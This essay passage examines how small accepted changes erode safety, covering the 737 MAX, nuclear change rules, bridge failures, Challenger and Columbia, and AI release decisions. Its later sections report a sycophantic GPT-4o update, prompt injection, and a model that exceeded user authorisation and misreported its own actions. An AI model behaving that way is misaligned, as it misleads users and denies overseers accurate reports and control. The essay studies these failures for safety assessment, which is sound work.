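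### What the 737 MAX inherited

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967. The MAX was its twelfth derivative, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017 by amending the existing type certificate. Two MAXs then crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people.

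The FAA then asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review how it had certified the flight controls, and the team reported its findings in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The MAX had to meet some standards from 1967, some from 2012, when Boeing applied for certification, and others from the years between. About 40 regulations had listed exceptions. The aircraft also kept the basic electronic layout of its predecessors, in which each digital flight-control function has its own computer, only loosely connected to the others.

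Boeing justified many of the exceptions by the MAX's similarity to the previous generation, the 737 NG. It argued, for example, that a different crew-alerting system might confuse pilots switching between the two. This assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced NG pilots. But some airlines, including Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone directly to the MAX. The pilots had changed, so part of the reason for keeping the old design no longer held.

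The MAX's engines were larger than the NG's and sat in a different position, which affected how the aircraft handled. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could lower the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing did this to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. The MAX would therefore have passed a comparison of handling alone, even though Boeing had added a new function to preserve that similarity.

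### How MCAS grew during development

Boeing first designed MCAS for certain turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the MAX behaved unacceptably when approaching a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover those conditions. AirInsight, an aviation news and analysis site, dates this redesign to 2016. The Joint Authorities Technical Review compared the successive versions of the software requirements with the safety analysis.

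| Version of the requirements | What MCAS covered | Safety analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Revision C | High speeds only | Boeing analysed failures of this version |
| Revision D | Low speeds as well | Boeing did not update the analysis |
| Revision E | The version in the certified aircraft | Boeing did not update the analysis |

Revision C was therefore the last assessed version of MCAS. Boeing decided it did not need a new analysis because it saw high speed as the critical case. Its engineers also did not consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already used a system with the same name. The review team disagreed, pointing to important differences in what the two systems did and how they worked.

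The analysis also included a small-step argument. If MCAS activated by mistake, it would move the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds, before the stabilizer had moved more than about 1.1 degrees, and could easily correct that movement. Boeing concluded that several mistaken activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to balance after each. This is like assuming that each accepted update restores the full safety margin. If the crew corrects only part of each movement, the next activation starts from a worse position. Preliminary evidence indicated that both aircraft had ended up extremely out of balance after MCAS activated.

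### Why reviewing each change separately missed the danger

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, and that the rule worked for individual changes but did not deal adequately with cumulative effects, the way systems work together, or human factors. Boeing presented each change and the areas it affected separately, and showed that each met the relevant regulation. Boeing also did most of its risk and failure analyses change by change, without examining the aircraft as a whole.

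The angle-of-attack sensors measure the angle at which the air meets the wing. The sensing system was the same as on the NG, and no change on the MAX affected it, so a reviewer who looked only at changes and the areas they affected had no reason to examine it. But the new software, MCAS, used the sensors' readings, which made the sensors more important because a false reading could now cause MCAS to push the nose down. The review team recommended that the FAA also consider areas *affecting* a change. An assessor can apply this to any similarity argument by checking whether an unchanged part is now used differently.

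Boeing's analysis of sensor failures had another weakness. It considered only the worst combination, in which one sensor gives no reading and the other gives a false one. Boeing had already classified this combination as catastrophic, so it saw no need to repeat the analysis after adding MCAS. But MCAS had made a false reading from a single sensor much more dangerous. An analysis of only the worst case cannot detect this sort of change, because a lesser failure can become far more serious without becoming the worst case.

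Fifty years of accumulated changes do not fully explain the crashes. MCAS was a single new function with a serious flaw, and designers of an entirely new aircraft could also have stopped their safety analysis at Revision C. The FAA had too few engineers overseeing Boeing and delegated much of the certification work to the company, including safety documents about MCAS. The review covered only the flight controls, and its members made individual recommendations without having to agree on them.

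Still, treating the MAX as a modified 737 made the flaw harder to find. Many of its certification documents were revisions of NG documents, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several of them. The team believed that the FAA's technical staff would probably have required further analysis of this new use of the stabilizer if they had known the details.

### Proposals for a fixed reference aircraft

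The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers and regulators assume a change affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer shows otherwise. Since Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020, the FAA has had an international working group and an advisory committee study the rules. It asked the committee to ensure that new guidance covers the aircraft as an integrated whole. But in August 2026 the changed product rule still contained the three exceptions that applied to the MAX.

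The most relevant proposal is for a "reference type design", a version of the aircraft for which the manufacturer has documented that the whole product meets an acceptable set of standards. Section 21.19 currently bases the decision about a new certificate on the proposed change. Under the proposal, the FAA would instead compare the resulting aircraft with the reference type design, so a series of small changes could add up to a substantial one even if the latest was minor.

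The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee does not generally favour the idea, but has proposed how the FAA could carry it out. Under its proposal, one certificate could have several reference designs, and the date of the latest application would not determine which edition of the standards each must meet. The committee argues that many large changes take longer than an application remains valid, and that moving the date could make planned safety improvements commercially unworkable. The international working group wants the whole reference aircraft to meet one edition of the standards without exceptions. An aircraft with as many exceptions as the MAX would not qualify, so a manufacturer could not use a partial assessment as a fresh starting point.

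The committee proposed a very high threshold for requiring a new certificate. A manufacturer would need one only when it could reuse little or none of the existing evidence. One of the committee's examples combines several changes to a helicopter, which gets a different number of main rotor blades, 40% more maximum take-off weight, and an integrated electronic system in place of separate instruments. But an aircraft could change a great deal and still keep enough old evidence to stay below the threshold. Comparing each version with a fixed reference version shows the total change, but the cumulative limit also has to be low enough for someone to act on that total.

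The committee's other proposals would help with smaller changes. They would define the area affected by a change to include handling, pilot workload and human factors as well as physical parts. The committee also recognises that a software update can change what an aircraft does without altering it physically. These are still recommendations. In June 2026 the FAA separately proposed to modernise the standards for large aircraft, partly to reduce the number of exemptions and special conditions.

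### Repeated minimal increases at nuclear plants

The US rule for changes to nuclear power plants, 10 CFR 50.59, explicitly allows small losses of safety. A plant's operator may make a change without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) unless the change alters the plant's technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. Four of these concern "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of an accident, or in the likelihood or consequences of an equipment malfunction. Others cover changes that could cause a new type of accident, or a malfunction whose result differs from any in the existing analysis.

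The rule does not define "minimal". The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, gives figures in *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Implementation* (2000), which the NRC endorsed. For the radiation dose that an accident could cause, an increase is minimal if it meets both of these conditions:

- it is no more than 10% of the difference between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit;
- the new dose does not exceed the NRC's review guideline for that accident, which may be lower than the limit.

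The permitted increase gets smaller as the dose approaches the limit. If *D* is the current dose and *L* is the limit, one change can raise the dose to at most

*D* + 0.1 × (*L* − *D*).

Each change therefore leaves at least 90% of the remaining margin, and *n* changes leave at least 0.9ⁿ of the original margin. Suppose, in invented units, that the current dose is 5, the limit is 25 and the review guideline is 15. The first change can raise the dose by 2, to 7, and the second by 1.8, to 8.8. After six changes of the largest permitted size, the dose is about 14.4, nearly three times the starting dose. A seventh would raise it to 15.4, above the guideline, so the operator would need approval.

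Under the first condition alone, the series could continue forever, although the dose would never reach the limit. The second condition stops the series at a fixed point. Under the same guidance, a 10% increase in the frequency of an accident can count as minimal, and eight such increases in a row would more than double the frequency. Here too the guidance relies on fixed standards, because the plant must still meet its design requirements however small each increase is.

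Operators must also keep records of their evaluations and report the changes to the NRC at least every two years. Reviewers can use these records and reports to add up the changes, but they have to do this themselves because each new evaluation starts from the plant as earlier changes have left it.

The criterion about different results is useful well beyond nuclear plants because it doesn't depend on the size of a change. An assessor applying it to MCAS would have asked whether a faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now do something it could not do before. It could, even though the sensor was the same and the software would move the stabilizer by only about a degree before the pilot was expected to respond.

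### Bridges whose secondary effects became the main ones

Adding up changes works only for properties on the list. In *Structural accidents and their causes* (1977), the engineers P. G. Sibly and A. C. Walker studied several major bridge failures, including those of the Dee (1847), Tay (1879), Quebec (1907) and Tacoma Narrows (1940) bridges. They found that some effect had been too small to matter much in early bridges of each type. As engineers built longer or lighter versions, that effect grew until it brought a bridge down.

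According to Sibly and Walker, the designers had generally provided the strength the accepted method required. But the method had been developed for earlier bridges, and over years of success engineers had forgotten its assumptions and limits. Each new bridge resembled the last successful one in every respect the method covered.

At Tacoma Narrows, in Washington State, engineers neglected movement caused by the wind. Bridge engineers had learned that the weight and cables of a long suspension bridge help keep it steady under traffic, so the deck could be less stiff. They made decks shallower and more slender, which saved money and looked elegant. The Tacoma Narrows bridge took this much further than other large bridges of its time.

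| Bridge | Opened | Main span | Span ÷ width of deck | Span ÷ depth of deck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate | 1937 | 1,280 m | 47 | 168 |
| Bronx-Whitestone | 1939 | 701 m | 31 | 209 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 853 m | 72 | 350 |

The span was not a record, so comparing lengths alone would not have revealed the danger. The designers had also allowed for the steady sideways push of winds stronger than the one that destroyed the bridge, but not for the way wind could make such a narrow, flexible deck move up and down and twist. Workers noticed the deck rippling before the bridge opened in July 1940. On 7 November, in a wind of about 42 miles (68 kilometres) per hour, it began to twist violently and then collapsed.

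Engineers could ignore this effect in heavier, stiffer bridges, but it wasn't new. Wind had damaged or destroyed several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century. The Bronx-Whitestone bridge also moved noticeably in the wind, and its owners later stiffened it. Anyone who had plotted the slenderness of successive decks, or recorded how much each one moved, would have had a warning.

A calculation shows why such an effect can stay hidden for so long. Suppose the main load on a structure grows in proportion to its size, a secondary effect grows with the cube of its size, and the secondary effect is 1% of the main load in the first version. If each version is 20% larger than the last, the ratio of the secondary effect to the main load grows by a factor of 1.2² = 1.44 each time.

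| Versions after the first | Secondary effect as a share of the main load |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 3% |
| 6 | 9% |
| 9 | 27% |
| 12 | 80% |
| 13 | 114% |

After six enlargements, an engineer could still reasonably call the effect secondary. After seven more, it exceeds the load the structure was designed for. Real effects seldom follow such a simple formula, but the example shows why success with smaller versions can be a poor guide to larger ones.

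Sibly and Walker chose bridges that had failed, so their study cannot show how often extending a design leads to failure. Many engineers have extended existing designs without trouble. The study is better evidence of how such failures happen, and of what an assessor should look for when each version is larger, lighter or faster than the last.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version had passed its tests, but it was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to replace it with the previous version on 28 April.

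*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch a year earlier. Before releasing this update, it ran safety tests and automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, and gave the new version to a small number of users to compare with the old one. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new model.

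None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work had not become part of the release process. The trial with users could even have hidden the problem, since people often like being agreed with and may rate a model higher because it is more sycophantic.

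Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The company weighed these impressions against good test results and positive user feedback. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

The update was also an example of small changes that were harmful together. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and better use of users' feedback and of the model's memory of past conversations. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is the company's own account, but it fits the pattern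 of the 737 MAX, where separate reviews also missed how the parts would work together.

It is harder to tell whether sycophancy had been growing over the earlier updates, because OpenAI did not measure it in its release process. The April update could have been one large step, or the last of several smaller ones that finally became obvious. A developer that keeps its old versions can find out by running a new test on all of them.

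OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was qualitative. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try new versions earlier, and announce even subtle updates. The sycophancy tests should catch a repeat of this failure. The changes to hands-on testing probably matter more for problems nobody has named yet, because the testers' unease was the only warning the company's own checks produced.

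### Working rules for the next change

The basic tool for this work is a running list of every change since the last assessed version, including those judged too minor to review. In this invented example, a company has made four changes to an infusion pump. The company requires a full review of any change that alters the flow rate by more than 1% or raises the temperature inside the case by more than 5 °C.

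| Change since the last assessed version | Effect on flow rate | Effect on temperature | Parts it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger motor | +0.4% | +3 °C | Battery |
| Radio link | None | +2 °C | Battery |
| Brighter screen | None | +2 °C | Battery |
| Faster processor | −0.3% | +4 °C | Battery, flow sensor |
| Total | +0.1% | +11 °C | |

No single change needs a review under the company's rule, but the total rise in temperature is more than twice the threshold. The net change in flow rate is only 0.1%, because one change raised it and another lowered it. Those two effects may not cancel in use if the stronger motor matters mainly when the battery is full and the processor matters mainly when the battery is low. The list should therefore show the separate changes as well as the net total.

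The last column helps the company decide which combinations to test. All four changes draw power from the battery, so the company should test them together on a nearly empty battery. The faster processor also uses the flow sensor, an old part that may now be used for something new. The column should also include people's attention, because several new alarms may each be easy to understand yet overwhelm a nurse when they sound at once.

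Ten changes can form 45 pairs and more than a thousand combinations, too many for most companies to test. But usually only the version with all ten changes is in service. The company should test that version as a whole, under the hardest conditions it is likely to meet, and then use the list to choose a few pairs for closer study. A change made late in development should go through the same process, because the earlier tests may have been run on a version that nobody will use.

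To find properties missing from the list, an assessor can start with the reason for the changes. If each version is lighter, its stiffness may be falling. If each version is more popular with users, the product may be getting better at pleasing them in ways that do them no good. The assessor can then look for effects the original designers ignored because they were too small to matter, and estimate how those effects grow as the design changes. People who use or test the product can also help, especially if they have a way to report that something seems wrong before they can say what it is. After such a report, someone should try to find a way to measure the problem and compare the current version, the previous one and the last assessed version.

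## Checking whether the standard of acceptance has moved

A company can record every change to a product, measure each one correctly and still approve something unsafe, because the limit it measures against may have moved. A list of changes won't show this, since the product itself may be unchanged. Diane Vaughan described the best-known case, a rubber seal in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which made her term "normalization of deviance" familiar. The seal failed on 28 January 1986, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart with seven people on board.

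### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first, and a layer of putty shielded them from hot gas. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center oversaw its work. The Presidential Commission on the accident (the Rogers Commission) found that neither organisation had expected hot gas to touch the rings, let alone burn them, so the original standard of acceptance was no damage at all.

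| Date | What NASA and Thiokol found | What they then accepted |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a first ring by 53 thousandths of an inch | The next flight, without discussing the damage at its review |
| December 1982 | The second ring might not seal if the first failed | A waiver of the rule that required a backup |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints on one flight | Erosion of up to 90 thousandths |
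| January 1985 | Hot gas had passed the first ring in four joints | A condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A first ring had never sealed, and had lost 171 thousandths | Further flights, each with its own waiver |

Vaughan saw the same cycle in each episode. A sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The next review started from what the last one had accepted. She says in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

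The 1981 erosion happened on the shuttle's second flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. It remained the deepest erosion found on a first ring in a field joint (a joint between two sections of the case), so later damage in those joints always looked mild by comparison.

The backup had been in doubt since 1977, when a pressure test showed that the joint opened slightly under load instead of closing. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, wrote that year that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In December 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring might not seal once the pressure had risen, and they officially reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver the following March, less than a week before the next launch. Many managers still believed that the second ring would work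 in all but the worst cases.

After the flight of February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could never exceed 90 thousandths of an inch. A ring with 95 thousandths of simulated erosion had sealed in a laboratory test, so Marshall recorded that the damage was no obstacle to future launches. The standard had moved from no expected damage to a limit of 90 thousandths, with a margin of about 5%. Damage also became more common as NASA began testing the field joints for leaks at a higher air pressure, which tended to blow holes in the putty and let jets of hot gas through to the rings. Only one of the first nine flights had a damaged field joint, compared with more than half of the flights whose joints were tested at the higher pressure.

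The January 1985 flight launched with its joints at 53 °F (12 °C), the coldest so far. Thiokol's analysis warned that cold made gas more likely to pass the first ring. By NASA's top-level review in February, the analysis had shrunk from 18 pages to one chart that didn't mention temperature. The chart called the risk acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy", although Marshall had stopped counting the backup as redundancy two years earlier. The chart's reference was the review of a 1984 flight, so the only support for the new decision was the old one.

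The ring that lost 171 thousandths of an inch flew that April, in the joint between a booster and its nozzle. The loss was nearly twice the supposed maximum, so Marshall imposed a launch constraint, which formally bars flying until someone has solved the problem or given good reason to think it will not recur. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights. He told the Presidential Commission that the task before each launch was to show that the latest damage was "within our experience base".

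This amounts to a rule that the limit after any flight is the worst damage that any flight has survived. Such a limit can never fall. The rule also makes familiar damage easy to overlook. NASA's reviewers concentrated on anomalies outside past experience, so each new kind of damage needed explaining only once and was routine after that.

The last flight had no waiver. In December 1985 Thiokol had asked NASA to close the erosion problem, although nobody had solved it. A Thiokol manager told the Commission that Marshall had asked him to do this. An entry dated 23 January 1986 marked the problem as closed, so the constraint never came up at the review for Challenger's launch five days later. Mulloy later called the entry an error.

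According to the Commission's chapter on the launch decision, on the evening before Challenger's launch Thiokol advised in writing against flying below 53 °F. Its managers then reversed the advice over their engineers' objections, and the officials who made the final decision did not know about the dispute. The joints were at 31 °F (−1 °C) at liftoff. Thiokol had based even the 53 °F limit on the coldest flight to have returned, although that flight had shown some of the worst damage.

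The managers that night looked only at flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern with temperature. Records of the undamaged flights were also on file, and including them makes the pattern clear. All four flights at 63 °F or below had damage in a field joint, compared with three of the twenty at 66 °F or above.

### The same object, judged by a different line

In the hospital's screening program, the software got worse while the rule stayed fixed, but with the O-rings it was mostly the rule that changed. A reviewer who compared the joints of 1986 with those of 1981 would have found a new putty, lighter cases and a stronger leak test, but the same basic seal. The standard in the papers that approved each flight changed far more, from no damage, to 90 thousandths, to whatever had already flown. To find this kind of drift, a reviewer has to compare the criteria and their dates.

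One of the commissioners suggested to Mulloy that NASA had accepted more erosion for flight as it saw more erosion, and that when damage exceeded the expected maximum, officials had decided they still had a margin. Mulloy agreed that this was true of the ring that never sealed.

The basis for calculating the margin had also changed. Mulloy told the Commission the margin was wide, because a ring could seal after losing 125 thousandths of an inch and no field joint had lost more than 53. But the early flight reviews had compared a predicted worst case of 90 with a tested limit of 95. The first comparison gives a factor of more than two, and the second gives a margin of about 5%. Anyone who reports a margin should keep using the pair of quantities they started with.

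### Foam strikes on Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and, according to *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, had breached the front edge of the left wing.

NASA had required that the tank shed no foam. SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster* recounts that the tank clearly failed this requirement on the first flight, in 1981, when debris ruined more than 300 of the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) states that foam may have come off on every mission. Foam from the left bipod ramp, the part that struck Columbia, had come off on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. The Board found that NASA had tolerated this "without sufficient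 engineering justification". Days after the accident, the shuttle program's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam and discounted it as the probable cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said. Vaughan thinks someone in his position might have said the same about O-ring erosion before 1986.

The board's history chapter is weaker confirmation of Vaughan's theory than it appears, because she largely wrote it herself, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. But the foam record does not depend on her. NASA had a written requirement, shuttle flights repeatedly violated it, and NASA kept flying.

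### Deviance or learning?

Vaughan argued against the view that NASA's managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. According to The Field Guide's summary, she found that nobody broke the rules and that the decision to launch came from conformity, not misconduct. Astronomy magazine writes that, on this account, NASA followed every prescribed procedure.

The Presidential Commission was harsher, and some of its evidence is hard to reconcile with hers. NASA's own rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and it did not. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Others object on moral grounds. NASA chose to keep flying a seal it did not understand when safer designs existed, and they think that saying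 this had come to seem normal excuses too much.

It also did not seem normal to everyone. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that they might lose a flight, and in October a colleague began a report on the seals with the word "HELP!" Vaughan's defenders can reply that the same engineers had accepted earlier flights. Boisjoly himself wrote in the memo that flying "without fear of failure" had been the accepted position until that summer, and he called that position a mistake.

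The disagreement affects what an organisation should do. Stricter enforcement might be enough if people broke good rules. But if they followed rules that had become too lax, an ordinary audit will find nothing wrong, because it is designed only to check whether people follow procedure. The shuttle record has some of both problems.

Critics also object that people usually apply the term after an accident. Standards often start out too strict, and an organisation that never relaxed one after seeing new evidence would be refusing to learn. In spring 1984, a fair-minded reviewer could have called accepting the 90-thousandths limit learning, since a calculation and a laboratory test both supported it. If the shuttle had retired safely, people might call it that today.

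One sign that is visible at the time, however, is how people respond when a prediction fails. Thiokol had said that erosion could not exceed 90 thousandths of an inch, and in April 1985 a ring lost 171. Mulloy attributed this to a weak leak test, which had passed a ring that could never have sealed, and said a stronger test would prevent it from happening again. That was a reasonable explanation for one ring, but as the astronaut Sally Ride pointed out at the hearings, if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, nobody had much reason to trust it for the field joints. People who relax a standard because they have learned something should be able to name in advance the result that would make them restore it.

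A second sign is that the main evidence for the relaxed standard is survival. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the program, and the 24 safe returns before it were weak evidence of a low risk. A vehicle that fails once in twenty flights will complete 24 in a row about 29% of the time, and one that fails once in ten will do so about 8% of the time. At 95% confidence, 24 successes rule out only a risk of more than about 12% per flight. The damaged rings were much better evidence than the safe landings, and they counted against relaxing the standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Presidential Commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette. Because NASA had "got away with it last time", each safe flight became a reason to relax the standard slightly.

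### Prompt injection and the absence of disaster

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to AI in his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. The essay is about prompt injection, in which an AI system carries out instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, email or document it reads. As quoted by Willison (2025), Rehberger argues that companies know a language model will not follow instructions reliably, least of all under attack, yet increasingly let it take actions that matter. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they become less careful or leave out human approval. He thinks they are mistaking the lack of a successful attack for good security.

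This is the same reasoning as in the O-ring case, and in one way the AI case is worse. Hot gas left marks on the rings, so engineers who took a booster apart could see how close it had come to failing. If nobody has attacked a company's AI assistant, the company learns nothing about how well the assistant would withstand an attack. Calculating risk from past safe flights also assumes that the next flight will resemble them, whereas attackers can wait until an assistant has access to something worth stealing.

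But the argument does not by itself establish normalization of deviance in Vaughan's sense. That would take a record of a particular company's earlier standard, such as requiring a person to approve every payment, and of the dated decisions that relaxed it because nothing had gone wrong. Without that record, it remains possible that the company never had the standard, which is also bad but calls for a different remedy, or that it replaced human approval with something better, such as strict limits on what the assistant can access.

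Willison worried that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused serious economic harm, and at the time he knew of no headline example. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents in which their models got into other organisations' systems. These incidents do not settle whether his worry was justified, because the models were acting during the companies' own tests and training, not on an outside attacker's hidden instructions.

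### When a company changes its standard openly

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In earlier versions, the company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the new version dropped this pledge, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In its headline, Semafor gave the purpose of the change as avoiding a slowdown in development.

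This case differs from the O-rings because Anthropic changed a published document on a known date. Anyone can compare the two versions, and people did argue about the change. At NASA, few of those involved seem to have noticed how far the limit had moved. If normalization of deviance means that a group forgets its own earlier standard, an open revision is not an example of it.

An openly announced change can still lower the standard, and announcing it does not show that the new standard is as safe as the old one. To judge that, a reviewer has to look at the kind of reason behind the change. Evidence that a danger is smaller than people thought is a reason to relax a safety limit, but a competitor's progress is only evidence of what a developer gives up by keeping the limit.

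If a careful developer stops alone and a careless one takes its place, the pause may make everyone less safe. This is a serious argument for letting a commitment to pause depend on what competitors are doing, but such a condition also makes one company's standard depend on another's behaviour. If two developers each promise to pause only when they are clearly ahead, neither has to stop while they are level, however dangerous their models become.

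In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, later described voluntary steps the company was taking. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company paused the general release of new advanced models, delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, and added a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model in research on its successors. Amodei said the six-week delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular risk.

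Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic did slow down, at some disadvantage to itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but adds that at other times it does not, and he considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate". A voluntary pause is harder for a reviewer to assess than the old pledge because it is a single decision, whereas the pledge named a condition under which the company would stop, and outsiders could ask whether that condition held. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish a policy framework on the pace of development. If the framework states what would trigger a pause and what would end one, outsiders will again be able to check whether those conditions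 hold.

### When a company refuses its own next version

OpenAI's standard held in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

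The decision is more notable because the model had improved in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that the model would carry on without permission. A company looking for a reason to release could have defended the result as a reasonable trade-off between a gain on one measure and a loss on another.

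Outsiders cannot tell what standard OpenAI applied to GPT-6.1, or whether it applied the same one to the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Mint also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI may have held GPT-6.1 to a fixed limit that GPT-6 had passed, or it may only have refused to go further in the same direction. Either would be better than the O-ring rule, but only a fixed limit would catch a slow decline.

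OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes improvements in slides, documents and spreadsheets, but gives no results for the behaviour that had held back GPT-6.1. The reference for a new version should be the last version that passed, never one that failed. In an invented example, an accepted model exceeds its instructions in 2% of tests, a rejected one in 6% and the rejected model's successor in 4%. The successor improves on the rejected model but exceeds its instructions twice as often as the accepted one.

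### Checks on the standard itself

Developers should keep dated copies of their acceptance criteria, each with the exact wording, the numerical limits, the test method and the reasons for the limits. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) does part of this in public by archiving the original text of safety goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal, set in February 2026, was to have an in-house method for finding ways past the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to be at least as good as all the outside testers in Anthropic's bounty program combined. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October, after a comparison with bounties on its biological-weapons filters. Because the archive keeps the original wording, readers can see that the goal also covered chemical weapons and ask whether that part was met.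 Anthropic may have a good answer, but readers would not have known to ask if it had replaced the goal with a summary of what it achieved.

**Reviewers should judge the current version by the oldest criteria.** Every eroded O-ring failed the original expectation of no damage, and the ring that lost 171 thousandths of an inch also failed the 1984 limit. The flights could continue only under the rule of staying within past experience, and anyone who had set out the three results together would have had to defend that rule. A version that fails an old criterion can still be released, since the criterion may have been wrong, but whoever approves the release should have to name the evidence that justified relaxing it. Reviewers should also apply any criteria that have become stricter, or those improvements will be lost.

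**Current reviewers can judge old cases again.** Criteria can stay the same on paper while people apply them more loosely. Suppose the hospital keeps the files of twenty past updates that were close to the limit, and its reviewers approved eight of them at the time. It removes the dates and decisions and gives the files to its current reviewers. If they approve fifteen of the same twenty, the standard has moved.

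**Record every exception and who granted it.** For the O-rings, the main entries would have looked like this:

| Date | Standard set aside | Who accepted the exception | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1983 | A critical part needs a working backup | Michael Weeks, NASA headquarters | An earlier review of the boosters |
| March 1984 | Hot gas does not reach the rings | NASA's top-level flight review | A calculation and a laboratory test |
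| July 1985 to January 1986, six times | An unsolved critical problem stops launches | Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall | A stronger leak test |

The last row is the most worrying because the same manager imposed the constraint and then waived it six times in a row. If a second waiver for the same problem had required approval from someone more senior, the matter would have reached NASA headquarters by the second of those flights. Each exception should also have an expiry date, so that the old standard returns unless someone renews the exception.

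## Deciding when to stop comparing and assess afresh

Comparing each version with the previous one has no built-in stopping point, so something must prompt a full assessment, just as an expiry date on an exception prompts someone to review a relaxed standard. A developer or regulator can cap the number of successive comparisons, allow comparison only with a fully assessed version, limit the total change, set a date for the next full assessment, or name events that require one.

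These rules would detect the decline of the hospital's screening program at very different times. Suppose the program starts at 95%, the developer updates it every month, and each update lowers that figure by one percentage point, the most the tolerance allows.

| Rule | Full assessment due | Lowest detection rate in use by then | Due if the loss is in something nobody measures |
|---|---|---|---|
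| At most three links | At update 4 | 92% | At update 4 |
| Compare only with a fully assessed version | At update 2 | 94% | Possibly never |
| At most five points of total loss | At update 6 | 90% | Possibly never |
| Once a year | After update 12 | 83% | After update 12 |
| After an incident | When someone notices harm | Unknown | When someone notices harm |

The two rules that depend on measurement work well for losses the hospital measures, but may miss others. Counting links or months is cruder, but it works even if nobody has thought of the right test. Most organisations will therefore want at least one rule of each kind, with a full assessment due as soon as any rule triggers one.

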